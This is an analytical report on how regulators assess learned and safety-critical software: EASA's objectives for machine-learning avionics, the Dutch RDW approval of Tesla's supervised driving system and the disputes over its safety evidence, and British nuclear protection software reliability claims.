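The company begins with requirements, including the conditions in which the adviser has to work. This operating domain can be narrower than the aeroplane's. For example, the aeroplane might handle a 25-knot crosswind while the adviser is meant only for crosswinds of up to 15 knots. Specialists then check whether the domain's list of parameters, their ranges and the links between them are correct and complete.

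The next step is data management, in which the company collects recordings, cleans them and divides them into three sets, for training, validation and final testing. It must be able to trace all data to their source and reproduce every change it made. Some traceability therefore remains, but it links data to their source rather than code to a requirement.

Cleaning the data can also create requirements that nobody wrote down at the start. If the engineers cap all headwind readings at 30 knots, the adviser will treat a 40-knot wind like a 30-knot one. EASA wants the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment to be told about these derived requirements.

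Before training, the company chooses the type of network and sets acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness. It then trains the network and records how the error fell. It must also confirm that the adviser cannot keep learning in flight, because EASA does not currently accept systems that do so.

The engineers then verify the trained model on the test set. EASA warns that changing the data or the settings in response to poor results can invalidate the test set and force the company to create a new one.

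During implementation, engineers convert the network into a form that the aircraft's computer can run, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits. They must show that the conversion has not changed the network's behaviour beyond a stated tolerance, and repeat the performance, stability and robustness checks on the converted version. Existing guidance covers much of this step, though EASA says graphics processors will need separate guidance.

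The last step specific to learning is "verification of verification", a check that the earlier checks were complete. The company checks whether the test data covered the defined operating domain. It must also have evaluated the model on all pairs of domain parameters. The adviser's six parameters form 15 pairs. If the company divides each parameter's range into ten intervals, it has 1,500 combinations of two intervals to cover, compared with a million combinations of all six. Testing pairs is therefore practical, but it could miss faults that occur only when three conditions are present at once, as the hover drone's fault did.

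### Are the data complete?

Objective DM-07 requires the company to verify its data, including their completeness. One method EASA suggests is to divide the operating domain into cells, like the million above, and count the data points in each. If the company has recorded 2,000 landings with 120 readings each, its 240,000 readings can fill at most 24% of the cells. Many of the empty cells may not matter because those conditions never occur together. Others may represent rare but possible conditions, such as a heavy aeroplane landing on a hot day in a strong crosswind.

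MLEAP, a two-year research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis, found that assessors must judge completeness case by case, and that this usually "requires extensive expert work and expert judgement". EASA has published the project's final report and cites this finding. The applicant's engineers judge completeness first, and EASA's specialists then decide whether to accept their judgement.

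Any coverage figure also depends on the list of parameters. Ice on the wings is not among the adviser's six. If the specialists who reviewed the list didn't think of it, the company could report full coverage even if the test data didn't include a single iced wing. The coverage figure therefore can't support the experts' opinion of the domain, because it is based on that opinion.

A dataset can cover the operating domain and still have the wrong proportions, such as too many calm days. For simple parameters such as altitude, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, and it tells applicants to decide beforehand how they will choose and check a method so that they don't justify a convenient one afterwards. For images, it points to a program from its work with Daedalean that estimates how likely a dataset is to have come from the operating domain. The estimates should be high for data from inside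 the domain and low for data from outside. As with the detectors in TÜV AUSTRIA's scheme, the program's ability to recognize outside data can be tested only on examples that somebody thought to collect.

EASA is less strict than TÜV AUSTRIA's designers about keeping test data separate. It may accept some overlap with the training data for low-criticality applications, but for safety-related ones the two sets must not share any data points. Read literally, that rule would still let the company put data from a single landing in both sets, which is the kind of leak TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors found in video data.

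### Will the model generalise?

Under objective LM-04, the applicant must provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Such a bound limits the gap between the error that developers measured and the error they should expect in operation. A classic version, which EASA gives as an example, is

G < √( (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ).

G is the gap, N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a type of network is. It is the largest number of examples for which networks of that type can produce every possible set of yes-or-no answers.

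Suppose each recommendation is either right or wrong, d is 10,000, and the company has a million independent examples. With δ at 0.05, the formula gives a gap of 0.23. A network that is wrong on 1% of its training examples might therefore be wrong up to 24% of the time in use. To reduce the gap to one percentage point, the company would need about 1.2 billion examples.

EASA and Daedalean encountered this problem in their joint project, CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), whose use case was a visual landing guidance system. EASA concludes from the project's 2020 report that bounds for neural networks are often too loose to be useful unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data.

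It therefore also accepts bounds from testing, which do not depend on the network's flexibility. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, about 15,000 independent test examples are enough to limit the gap to one percentage point with 95% confidence. (The zero-failure rule in the previous section needed only 299 samples because it allowed no failures.) As with the cooling tower, each example has to be a whole run, so the company might need nearly 15,000 landings. Even then, an uncertainty of one percentage point is far larger than the failure rates that aviation authorities accept for serious failures, a difficulty discussed in the section on nuclear protection software.

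Under a second objective, LM-14, the company checks its bound against the test data and records the result. EASA does not say how small the gap has to be. The company proposes a figure, and the authority's specialists decide whether it is good enough.

### Stability and robustness

EASA uses "stability" in two senses, both different from the closed-loop stability of the first section. One, in Objective LM-11, is the stability of the learning algorithm. To check it, the company might train the adviser twenty times with different random starting weights and slightly different data. If eighteen versions recommend 60% throttle in a particular tailwind and two recommend 45%, the data do not determine the throttle setting for that tailwind. The company can collect more recordings of tailwinds, but someone must first decide whether a difference of that size matters.

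Objective LM-12 applies to the finished model and concerns a property close to local robustness. The applicant tests how much the output changes when the inputs fluctuate slightly, for example because of sensor noise, in ordinary conditions and at the edges of the operating domain. It might decide that a one-knot error in airspeed may change the recommended throttle by at most two percentage points. EASA lets the applicant propose this limit for passing the test, adding only that the disturbance should be representative of the operating domain.

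To meet objective LM-13, on robustness in adverse conditions, the company needs test cases at the limits of the domain and outside it. It also needs "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines as cases that do not follow from the requirements but may still disrupt the model. Under DO-178C, by contrast, all robustness tests derive from requirements, so a reviewer can compare the tests with the list of requirements and see what is missing. There is no such list for adversarial cases, so their quality depends on the testers' inventiveness or on a search program that looks for inputs on which the model performs badly.

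Formal methods, which prove that a property holds for every input in a given region, could reduce this dependence. EASA has explored them with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace in the ForMuLA project, whose use case was a network that predicts a bearing's remaining life. In Issue 2, EASA calls formal methods promising for this objective but notes that they appear limited to local evaluations. For example, they can prove that no small disturbance around a particular reading changes the throttle by more than two percentage points, but not that the adviser is robust throughout its domain. The section on ACAS Xu covers what such proofs have achieved so far.

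None of these objectives requires evidence that the aeroplane settles onto its approach when the pilot follows the advice. EASA considers that traditional methods already cover verification of the complete system. This is reasonable, because a flight test can show that an approach was unstable regardless of what produced the advice. But imitation can lead to situations missing from the recorded data, and the evidence about data and generalisation reveals little about them, so certification has to rely more on flight tests than it would for conventional software.

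### How the FAA's approach differs

The FAA's order contains no objectives for learned software. It assumes that applicants will use DO-178B or DO-178C and says that other methods may need additional policy and guidance "on a project-by-project basis". Reviewers can address an unusual design in an issue paper, which documents an open question in a particular project. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still described uncertainty in June 2026 about how to certify learned software for uses such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

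EASA has published its questions before most companies have applied, so applicants can plan their data collection around them and outsiders can criticise them. However, EASA has to write new guidance for each kind of learning. The FAA's general instructions apply to anything new, but an applicant can learn less from them about what will satisfy the reviewer.

In practice the two authorities are closer than this suggests. EASA also settles details project by project, and says it can refer to the concept paper in a certification review item, which serves much the same purpose as an FAA issue paper. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for designs that the existing rules do not cover. Both authorities may also use the same standard, which a joint committee of EUROCAE and its American counterpart,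 SAE International, is writing. The committee will publish the same text as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee dates from 2019 and includes people from industry, universities and the authorities.

A harder question for both is whether their reviewers can judge the evidence. In a paper for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggested questions for early talks with applicants, including what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence the authority itself needs, and what it can review directly and what "may need independent assessment". An authority that asks a company for generalisation bounds needs someone who can tell a sound bound from a meaningless one, and a specialist in conventional flight software may never have had to do that.

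### The rules and standards in late 2026

EASA is turning its guidance into rules under a task called RMT.0742. According to the terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task responds to the EU's AI Act and aims to ensure that AI is trustworthy enough for safe use in aviation. On 10 November 2025 the agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications. On its consultation page, EASA says it wants to support AI in the aviation domains that the Act names and possibly extend the framework to others later. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would adapt the general framework to each domain's regulations. When EASA listed its recent work for the Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, it included the first proposal but not the second.

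The joint standard is still a draft, and it is also late. The committee circulated a draft for comment in August 2025, as announced in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and then hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The target date is now six months later.

Issue 2 of the guidance is mainly suited to supervised learning, which includes imitation. EASA limits unsupervised learning, which uses training examples without correct answers attached, to software whose failure would have minor consequences, partly because generalisation is harder to demonstrate.

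EASA's concept papers first covered reinforcement learning, the method behind the hover controller in the first section, in the proposed Issue 3, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June. Issue 3 also covers advanced automation, in which people may supervise from a distance or not at all. EUROCAE plans a separate report on reinforcement learning and the gaps in ED-324, with a target date of June 2027. This plan suggests that the first edition of ED-324 will not fully cover controllers trained with reinforcement learning.

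None of these documents names a certified learned flight controller. EASA's special conditions show that projects to certify learned software are under way. But in its September 2026 paper, the agency still described pilot assistance as something developers were exploring, and expected early uses to be "incremental rather than dramatic". A throttle adviser, which a pilot can ignore, would fit that description much better than a network that moves the throttle itself.

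## Road vehicles: the Dutch approval of Tesla's end-to-end driving system

Unlike a throttle adviser, which a pilot can ignore, Tesla's learned controller steers, brakes and accelerates the car itself. It drives on motorways and city streets, changes lanes, and handles junctions and roundabouts. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it on 10 April 2026, when Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised. This made the Netherlands the first European country to allow the system outside test drives, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* (2026).

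The driver has to supervise the system at all times. RDW insists that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel, though not necessarily on it. A driver who keeps ignoring the system's warnings temporarily loses the use of it. RDW therefore had to assess a neural network together with a person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

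American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the authorities check them afterwards. In the EU an authority has to approve the design first, so RDW had to decide before any sale whether Tesla's evidence was good enough.

### Why the system does not fit UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 contains the technical rules for systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. Some rules set numerical limits, and others state when the system may start a manoeuvre or must warn the driver. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a presentation for RDW, gives two reasons why a system like Tesla's may not meet all of them.

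One is that such a system sometimes "cannot practically be bound by specific limits". A conventional system has separate parts for sensing, planning and acting, and its engineers can write a limit into the planning part, such as a limit on sideways acceleration in bends. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online dashboard with the company's evidence for the approval, uses a threshold of 3 metres per second squared. Sideways acceleration is v²/r, where v is the speed and r the radius of the bend. For a radius of 60 metres, the planner can calculate a maximum speed of √(3 × 60) = 13.4 metres per second, or 48 km/h, and never command a higher one.

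Tesla's system is "end-to-end": one large model, trained to imitate good human drivers, turns sensor readings into steering and speed commands. It might take a bend at 47 km/h nearly every time, even though nobody programmed a 48 km/h limit into it. If the drivers it imitates swerve around a fallen cyclist, it may swerve too and briefly exceed the limit, which is probably what most people would want.

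The other reason is that traditional tests rely on repeat runs giving the same result. With frozen weights, the network gives the same output for the same input, but its cameras never deliver exactly the same input twice, because conditions such as the light change. An examiner can therefore infer less about the next run from a pass on the test track than with a system that first reduces the scene to a few distances and speeds.

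Both reasons are sound, but they don't explain all five exemptions Tesla requested. Two of them, one for motorways and one for other roads, let the car start manoeuvres itself and omit reminders to hold the wheel, provided it can monitor the driver visually. A third lets the car start a manoeuvre even if it has just detected that the driver is inattentive. The other two allow harder cornering and, in certain cases, driving above the speed limit to keep up with traffic.

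The cornering exemption follows fairly directly from the technology, but the exemption from reminders does not, since a car can remind its driver to hold the wheel whatever kind of software steers it. Tesla also complains that some of the rules "limit usability and comfort" in ways that put people off using a safer product, which may be a good argument for changing the rules but has little to do with neural networks.

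### What Article 39 requires instead

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation lets a manufacturer apply for approval of "new technologies or new concepts" that are incompatible with existing rules. The word "concepts" may be broad enough to cover hands-free driving. The manufacturer must explain the incompatibility, describe the measures that make the product at least as safe as the waived requirements would, and present test results proving it. If it does all this, the authority must grant approval. Ford used the same route to get approval for BlueCruise, its hands-free motorway system.

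Article 39 sets no pass mark. TÜV AUSTRIA's applicants have to state a minimum performance and then test against it, but RDW first had to judge how much safety each waived requirement provides. To waive the requirement for reminders to hold the wheel, for example, it needed some idea of how much longer drivers take to react with their hands in their laps. Specialists can measure that delay, but RDW still had to judge whether the better attention that comes from stricter eye monitoring makes up for it.

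RDW's description of the outcome has become more cautious. In April, RDW wrote that the system "is safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* described it as "at least as safe", which is all that Article 39 requires. In both statements, RDW gives the same reason, the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver. RDW does not claim in either statement that the network is robust on its own, and both could be true of a mediocre network with a very attentive driver.

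### The steps of the assessment

Gouweleeuw and Mostert show the approval as a series of steps. They don't say what kind of examination each step involves, so the last column of this table is an interpretation based on what such steps usually contain.

| Step | What the examiners look at | What mainly settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-management audit | How the company finds, records and corrects hazards | Fixed questions |
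| Safety-concept assessment | How the design keeps people safe when something fails | Expert |
| Simulation-tool assessment | Whether simulated drives match real ones | Measurement, then expert |
| Track tests | Planned situations on a closed course | Measurement |
| Public-road validation | Behaviour in ordinary traffic | Expert, with counts of events |
| Final safety-concept review | Whether all the evidence together is sufficient | Expert |
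| In-service monitoring | Incidents and performance after approval | Measurement, then expert |

The fixed questions must have made up a good part of the work. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports more than 400 requirements. But the exemptions removed some requirements where the learned controller differs most from a conventional one, so the experts had the most to decide where the checklist was weakest.

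The presentation also mentions a "driving behaviour exam", presumably on public roads. Comparing this to a human driving test can mislead. An examiner who sees a learner give way properly at ten junctions can assume that the learner understands the rule and will follow it at the eleventh. The examiner can't assume this of a network, which may fail on a scene very like those it handled well. Elsewhere the slides mention "proving statistical relevance", which suggests that RDW knew a few good drives would not be enough.

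RDW says it examined and tested the system for over 18 months. Its own tests took more than 3,000 hours and consisted of over 1,000 runs, on test tracks and public roads, in busy city traffic and in extreme weather. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe.

RDW can't have driven most of the 1.8 million kilometres itself, because covering them in 3,000 hours would take an average speed of 600 km/h. At a more plausible 50 km/h, it would have driven 150,000 kilometres, or about 8% of the total. The rest must have come from Tesla, or at least from driving outside RDW's own test hours. RDW acknowledges using Tesla's data and says that it checked how the company had collected them, and that its data experts independently reviewed the statistical analysis. Such expert review is useful because a statistician can find a bad comparison without knowing anything about neural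 networks, but it depends on Tesla's logs containing every event that matters.

Neither the presentation nor the June explanation says that RDW examined the training data, the training procedure or the weights. The presentation lists the evidence for the exemptions as data, studies and test reports, followed by checks in simulation, on the track and on the road. EASA, by contrast, wants applicants to trace all their training data to a source. Most of the file is confidential, so RDW may have looked at such records during the safety-concept assessment without saying so. But its published case for the approval is based on how the car and driver behaved and how the company manages safety.

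That leaves out the kind of insight the expert in the hover-drone example had. Someone with access to Tesla's training clips could count how many show cyclists filling the lane on a Dutch street, or low sun over a wet road. If almost none did, they could ask for tests in those conditions. Without access, the testers have to guess which conditions the training data rarely covers.

### What 24 million kilometres can show

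In June RDW reported that, since the approval, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". The zero-failure rule from the section on TÜV AUSTRIA gives a rough estimate of how strong this evidence is.

The rule applies to one kind of event at a time. RDW's explanation doesn't define a relevant incident, so take deaths, which would surely count. With no deaths in 24 million kilometres, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

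3 / 0.024 billion km = 125 deaths per billion km.

The Netherlands has around 700 road deaths a year, and motor vehicles there drive very roughly 140 billion kilometres, which gives a rate of about 5 deaths per billion kilometres. The upper limit is 25 times as high. At the national rate, the Teslas would be expected to have 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres, so they were likely to have none. Even at five times the national rate, they would have had a 55% chance of no deaths.

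To show that the death rate is below 5 per billion kilometres, Tesla's customers would have to drive 600 million kilometres without a death. At the pace of the first two months, that would take more than four and a half years. Even then, the benchmark would be rather lenient, because the national figure includes old cars and motorcycles.

The evidence from before the approval is even weaker for rare events. Tesla reports no collisions caused by the system in 793,000 miles (about 1.28 million kilometres) of test driving in eight European countries. By the same rule, that record is compatible with a rate of one collision every 425,000 kilometres.

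All of these figures describe the network and the driver together. If the network made a dangerous mistake every 20,000 kilometres and drivers failed to correct one in 1,000, there would be one crash per 20 million kilometres. A network that made ten times as many mistakes would have the same crash rate if its drivers missed only one in 10,000. The number of times drivers had to take over would help distinguish these cases, but RDW's explanation doesn't include it.

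The drivers may also have been at their most careful. The 24 million kilometres were spread over 40,000 cars, an average of 600 kilometres per car, so most owners were still new to the system. A driver who has seen the system handle the same roundabout 200 times may well pay less attention than one who has seen it five times. If so, the crash rate could rise without any change in the network.

### The dispute over the evidence

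The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, wrote to RDW six days after the approval. ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asks RDW to publish its evidence that the system improves road safety. ETSC notes that European cars must already have automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping systems. It cites American research that found no convincing evidence that assisted driving improves safety beyond what such systems achieve.

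ETSC also asked questions that a good safety auditor might ask, such as whether the monitoring can tell that a driver is holding a phone, whether RDW tested the system at night, and whether it considered how drivers behave after weeks or months of use. Another question was whether RDW knew about an American investigation into whether the system detects when glare has degraded its camera images. Detecting this is a matter of robustness in the DO-178C sense, and ordinary mileage provides little evidence about it unless glare happens to occur.

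RDW and Tesla have given partial answers. In its June explanation, RDW mentions extreme weather but not darkness. Tesla says it ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities, by day and night, with no safety-critical events. But ETSC later wrote to ministers asking for public answers from "someone other than the manufacturer".

RDW has said that it can't always provide details, because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. According to Popa, Tesla asked for confidentiality in 2024. Protecting trade secrets is a reasonable ground for withholding training data or source code, but it seems a weaker one for withholding the number of takeovers or the definition of a relevant incident.

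Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported in June that Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch regulators safety figures that independent researchers called misleading marketing. RDW and the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, denied that the regulator had been misled, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). In its explanation, RDW says that it used European data and compared recent Teslas without the system with test vehicles that had it.

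This answers the complaint about the marketing figures, but the two groups of cars may have had different kinds of drivers. Tesla calls its European test vehicles an "engineering fleet". If trained test drivers supervised the system while ordinary owners drove the other cars, the drivers could account for part of any difference in safety.

Tesla made its evidence dashboard public on 1 September, ahead of a possible EU vote. Reuters quoted the company as calling it "one of the key pieces of evidence" behind the Dutch approval. Its largest collision study covers nearly 2 billion miles driven with the system in North America in 2025. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent, depending on the type of road, than in ordinary driving in Teslas that have active safety features such as emergency braking. The reduction was 71% to 90% when the baseline was older Teslas without those features.

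Separating the results by road type was sensible because the system drove 63% of its miles on motorways, compared with 46% for manually driven cars. But Tesla admits that the study doesn't adjust for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that it should not count as proof of causation.

The effect of such a gap can be large. Suppose that on one type of road the crash rate is 1 per million kilometres in good conditions and 3 in bad ones, whether the system or the owner is driving. If 90% of the driving with the system is in good conditions, but only 60% of the driving without it, the system's crash rate will be 1.2 and the owners' will be 1.8, so the system will look a third safer even though it drives no better.

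American results may also not apply at all. RDW wrote in April that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If that is right, the billions of miles on the dashboard are at best indirect evidence about the product RDW approved.

The most detailed criticism appeared in October, in a report by Kirkham, Roy and Mannes of Reuters, who had obtained hundreds of pages of correspondence between Tesla and regulators in seven countries. Claims Journal reprinted their report as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), and UA.News' *Tesla sought to reduce scope of FSD review in the Netherlands* summarises the findings. Tesla disputed a bill of €365,000 for five months of RDW's work and said it would not pay until it saw an hourly account. A week later, an RDW employee invited the company to suggest how the authority could reduce its efforts.

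Tesla also wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an RDW inspector present at the tests. RDW proposed watching part of the testing remotely and agreed to tell Tesla about specific tests in advance. In an exchange about software updates, an RDW representative wrote that the authority did not want to go too deeply into the technical details.

How much this matters is debatable. Advance notice is normal for many track tests, which need a prepared car and a safety driver, but it rules out surprise tests. Companies also commonly argue about the price of examinations they pay for. Playtech's *Tesla a făcut presiuni asupra autorităților europene pentru aprobarea conducerii automate* (2026) notes that the documents don't show that the system is unsafe or that RDW broke the law. RDW told Reuters that its dealings with manufacturers do not affect its independence or thoroughness. Still,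 the remark about updates fits the published evidence, in which RDW concentrates on the system's behaviour and says little about how the software works.

Seven road-safety researchers who reviewed the method of Tesla's European study for Reuters objected to its small sample and its reliance on indirect signs of danger, such as hard braking, sharp turns, honking and turn-signal use. In their view, such data don't prove that the system prevents crashes or deaths. The dashboard's own warning about cause partly supports this view.

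Indirect signs of safety, such as hard braking, are common enough to compare after a few thousand kilometres. They indicate crash risk if the things that cause hard braking also cause crashes. A human who brakes hard has often noticed a danger late, so fewer hard stops probably mean better driving. A network might drive smoothly and still fail to detect a cyclist, in which case it would not brake hard.

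### Speed limits, updates and the EU vote

The exemption for exceeding the speed limit has since caused the most trouble. Drivers could let the system go up to 50% over the limit, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over 'speeding'* reported that in June the Swedish Transport Administration urged EU countries to vote against approval until Tesla removed this ability. According to Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h*, a Belgian pedestrian-safety group found speeding on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches it tested.

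Tesla had also measured speeding, but it compared the car's speed with that of surrounding traffic. It took 708 random samples of European driving in which the system exceeded the detected speed limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median of the traffic around it. Tesla's result and the Belgian one may both be correct. Whether a car doing 40 in a 30 zone passes depends on whether the examiner compares its speed with the limit or with other cars' speeds, and more measurements can't determine which comparison to use.

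On 3 November RDW announced changes that Tesla had requested. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that the speed margin is now capped at 10% and resets to zero whenever the car starts. The system's name also changed to Tesla Assisted Driving. Germany had demanded both changes in return for its support. Later that month RDW approved stricter driver monitoring, with earlier warnings. Drivers must also keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h where such speeds are legal, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

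These changes suggest that Tesla can put at least some specific limits on an end-to-end system when a government insists. Capping a speed setting is simpler than capping every movement of the steering wheel, but an authority could reasonably ask, for each exemption, whether the network can't be made to comply or the manufacturer would just prefer that it didn't.

After checking how the system behaved with the November changes to its speed margin and name, RDW treated them as minor and kept the approval in force. TÜV AUSTRIA would be stricter, since its certificate covers only one set of weights. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that RDW assesses how updates affect the exemptions, but they do not say how much retraining would require new road tests. This will matter for the forthcoming version 15. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had described it as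 a model with ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Such a network would be a different controller, and the kilometres driven with the old one would be only indirect evidence of how it behaves.

Other countries can accept the Dutch approval for their own roads, and by mid-November ten had: Belgium, Croatia, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. Popa observes that the first five tested nothing themselves. Their acceptance therefore adds no evidence about the controller, but it makes more roads depend on RDW's judgement, including roads with conditions that RDW may not have tested. According to ETSC, when a Swiss representative asked in July who would analyse the monitoring data from these countries, RDW replied that it would contact the national authorities if a situation arose there.

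RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually. ETSC also wants independent investigators to examine crashes, as they do in aviation, because a fault in the software affects every car that runs it. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* notes that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board for this work.

Approval for the whole EU needs a vote by the member states in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. At least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, had expected the vote in October. On 1 December ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gave 15 December as a possible date. The eleven countries that allow the system have only about 16% of the EU's population. Adding Germany and Italy, which have called for quick approval, would bring the share to a little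 under half. France, which has been testing the system since September, has objected to speeding in towns, and Sweden still wants no margin above the speed limit.

EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026) reports that a draft of separate UN rules for vehicles that drive themselves was approved in January 2026, and that it moves away from prescriptive hardware requirements. EVXL says this draft helped make the Dutch approval legally possible, but RDW's presentation cites Article 39. For driver assistance, RDW expects the approval to start a public discussion about new or amended rules, as Article 40 of the EU regulation provides. The aim is to write requirements that do not depend on the technology. Regulators will have to decide how much evidence "equivalent safety" requires, which RDW's experts have so far decided for only one product and mostly in private.

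## Nuclear protection software: process evidence, independent review and estimates of rare failure

Article 39 set no pass mark for Tesla's system, and RDW published no figure for how often it may fail. Operators of British nuclear plants must commit to a figure for the reliability of a reactor's protection system, which monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down when they leave their safe range. The system rarely has to act, so engineers state its reliability as a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not act when it has to.

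The protection software discussed here is conventional code, but its review is a useful example for judging learned controllers, because experts examined the software at great length and then had to turn their opinions into probabilities. Statisticians have studied how reliable such probabilities are.

### The two-part demand

*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), tells the office's inspectors to expect two kinds of evidence.

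One is "production excellence", which requires the operator to show that the supplier worked to a high standard from the first specification to the installed system, with recognised technical practices, quality management and a test programme that checks every function. People who took no part in the specification or design must carry out some of the checks.

The other is independent confidence-building. A team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, analyses its code, checks how the supplier designed and produced it, and assesses the tests. The team should use different methods from the supplier's where practical, because a second run of the same tool would probably miss the same faults.

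If the independent team finds many faults, ONR treats them as a sign that the production process was poor. The operator must correct the faults, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks.

The guide also limits the failure probability an operator can claim. Without a strong justification, the claim should be no better than about 0.3, or three failures in ten demands. With both kinds of evidence, the best claim ONR considers justifiable for a single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands. No formula converts a good review into a probability between these limits. ONR wants the case to depend mainly on deterministic methods, such as code analysis, with statistical testing in support. A research report for ONR recommended more guidance on how independent confidence-building can support best estimates of software reliability,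 which suggests that these estimates still depend heavily on judgement.

### What experts made of the Sizewell B software

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computerised primary protection system, according to The Independent. The system had about 100,000 lines of code. A much simpler secondary system, which used no computers, backed it up. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary only against the "less unlikely" ones.

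This division is sensible. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the primary system fails on one demand in 1,000, the fault will go unchecked once in 10 million years. With the same system, a fault that occurs every year would go unchecked once in 1,000 years, so it needs a second barrier.

The nuclear inspectorate refused to let the software operate until the owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that the inspectorate wanted excellent production, independent design assessment and comprehensive testing. These requirements are essentially the same as the present two-part demand.

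Analysts also examined the code with MALPAS, a tool that checks a program without running it. Ward (1993) calls this work retrospective in the title of *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, so the supplier had probably not written the code with the analysis in mind. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the analysis the largest of its type ever attempted. But some of the more complex parts of the code could not be analyzed, and those were presumably among the most likely places for a fault.

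The tests were intensive, but they did not represent the demands the reactor would make in operation, so nobody could calculate a failure probability directly from them.

A British Computer Society task force argued in an open letter, reported by The Independent, that the software was too long and complex to be completely reliable. The government's nuclear safety advisers worried that the software would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system would not provide enough backup.

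The original requirement for the primary system was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Littlewood reports a consensus among the experts that the evidence supported only 10⁻³. This turned out to be sufficient when the safety case for the whole plant was re-examined.

The review made the claim ten times weaker. But Littlewood describes the way experts combine such evidence as "quite informal", and his account gives no calculation to show why the factor was ten rather than three or thirty. A sceptic could add that the requirement was relaxed once the software had failed to meet it, though the first requirement may have been stricter than the plant needed.

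Engineers could have settled the probability of failure on demand by testing. The zero-failure rule from the section on TÜV AUSTRIA requires about 4,600 representative demands without a failure to show a probability of 10⁻³ or lower with 99% confidence, and about 46,000 to show 10⁻⁴ or lower. According to Littlewood, engineers ran a test of the larger size on the Sizewell software, but only after licensing.

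*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group chaired by Littlewood, concluded that only "quite modest" levels of reliability can be demonstrated for software, and that safety cases should not require more. Requirements have nevertheless become stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) compares the 10⁻⁷ needed for Sizewell B's protection as a whole with 10⁻⁹ for the UK EPR, the design later chosen for Hinkley Point C.

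If no single computer-based system can be credited with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴, a figure like 10⁻⁹ has to come from multiplying the failure probabilities of several systems. The multiplication is valid only if the systems fail independently, and whether they do is also a matter of expert judgement. ONR therefore asked for a justification of the UK EPR's reliability figures, both separately and in combination. The engineering firm Atkins planned an even larger proof with MALPAS for Hinkley Point C, according to Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software*.

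### Why nobody can test for 10⁻⁹ per hour

Aviation has long had a target of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argue that no feasible test can show that software meets this target. Their arguments depend on several premises that can be disputed.

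**Software has a failure rate.** Nobody knows when an input that triggers a fault will next arrive, so to the user the failures come at random. Some engineers prefer to call a program simply right or wrong, because a faulty one fails every time it receives such an input. A neural network with frozen weights also fails every time it receives such an input, and its failures also come at random to the user.

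Critical aircraft systems need a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note that at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given system. Each aircraft has many critical systems, which raises the overall risk.

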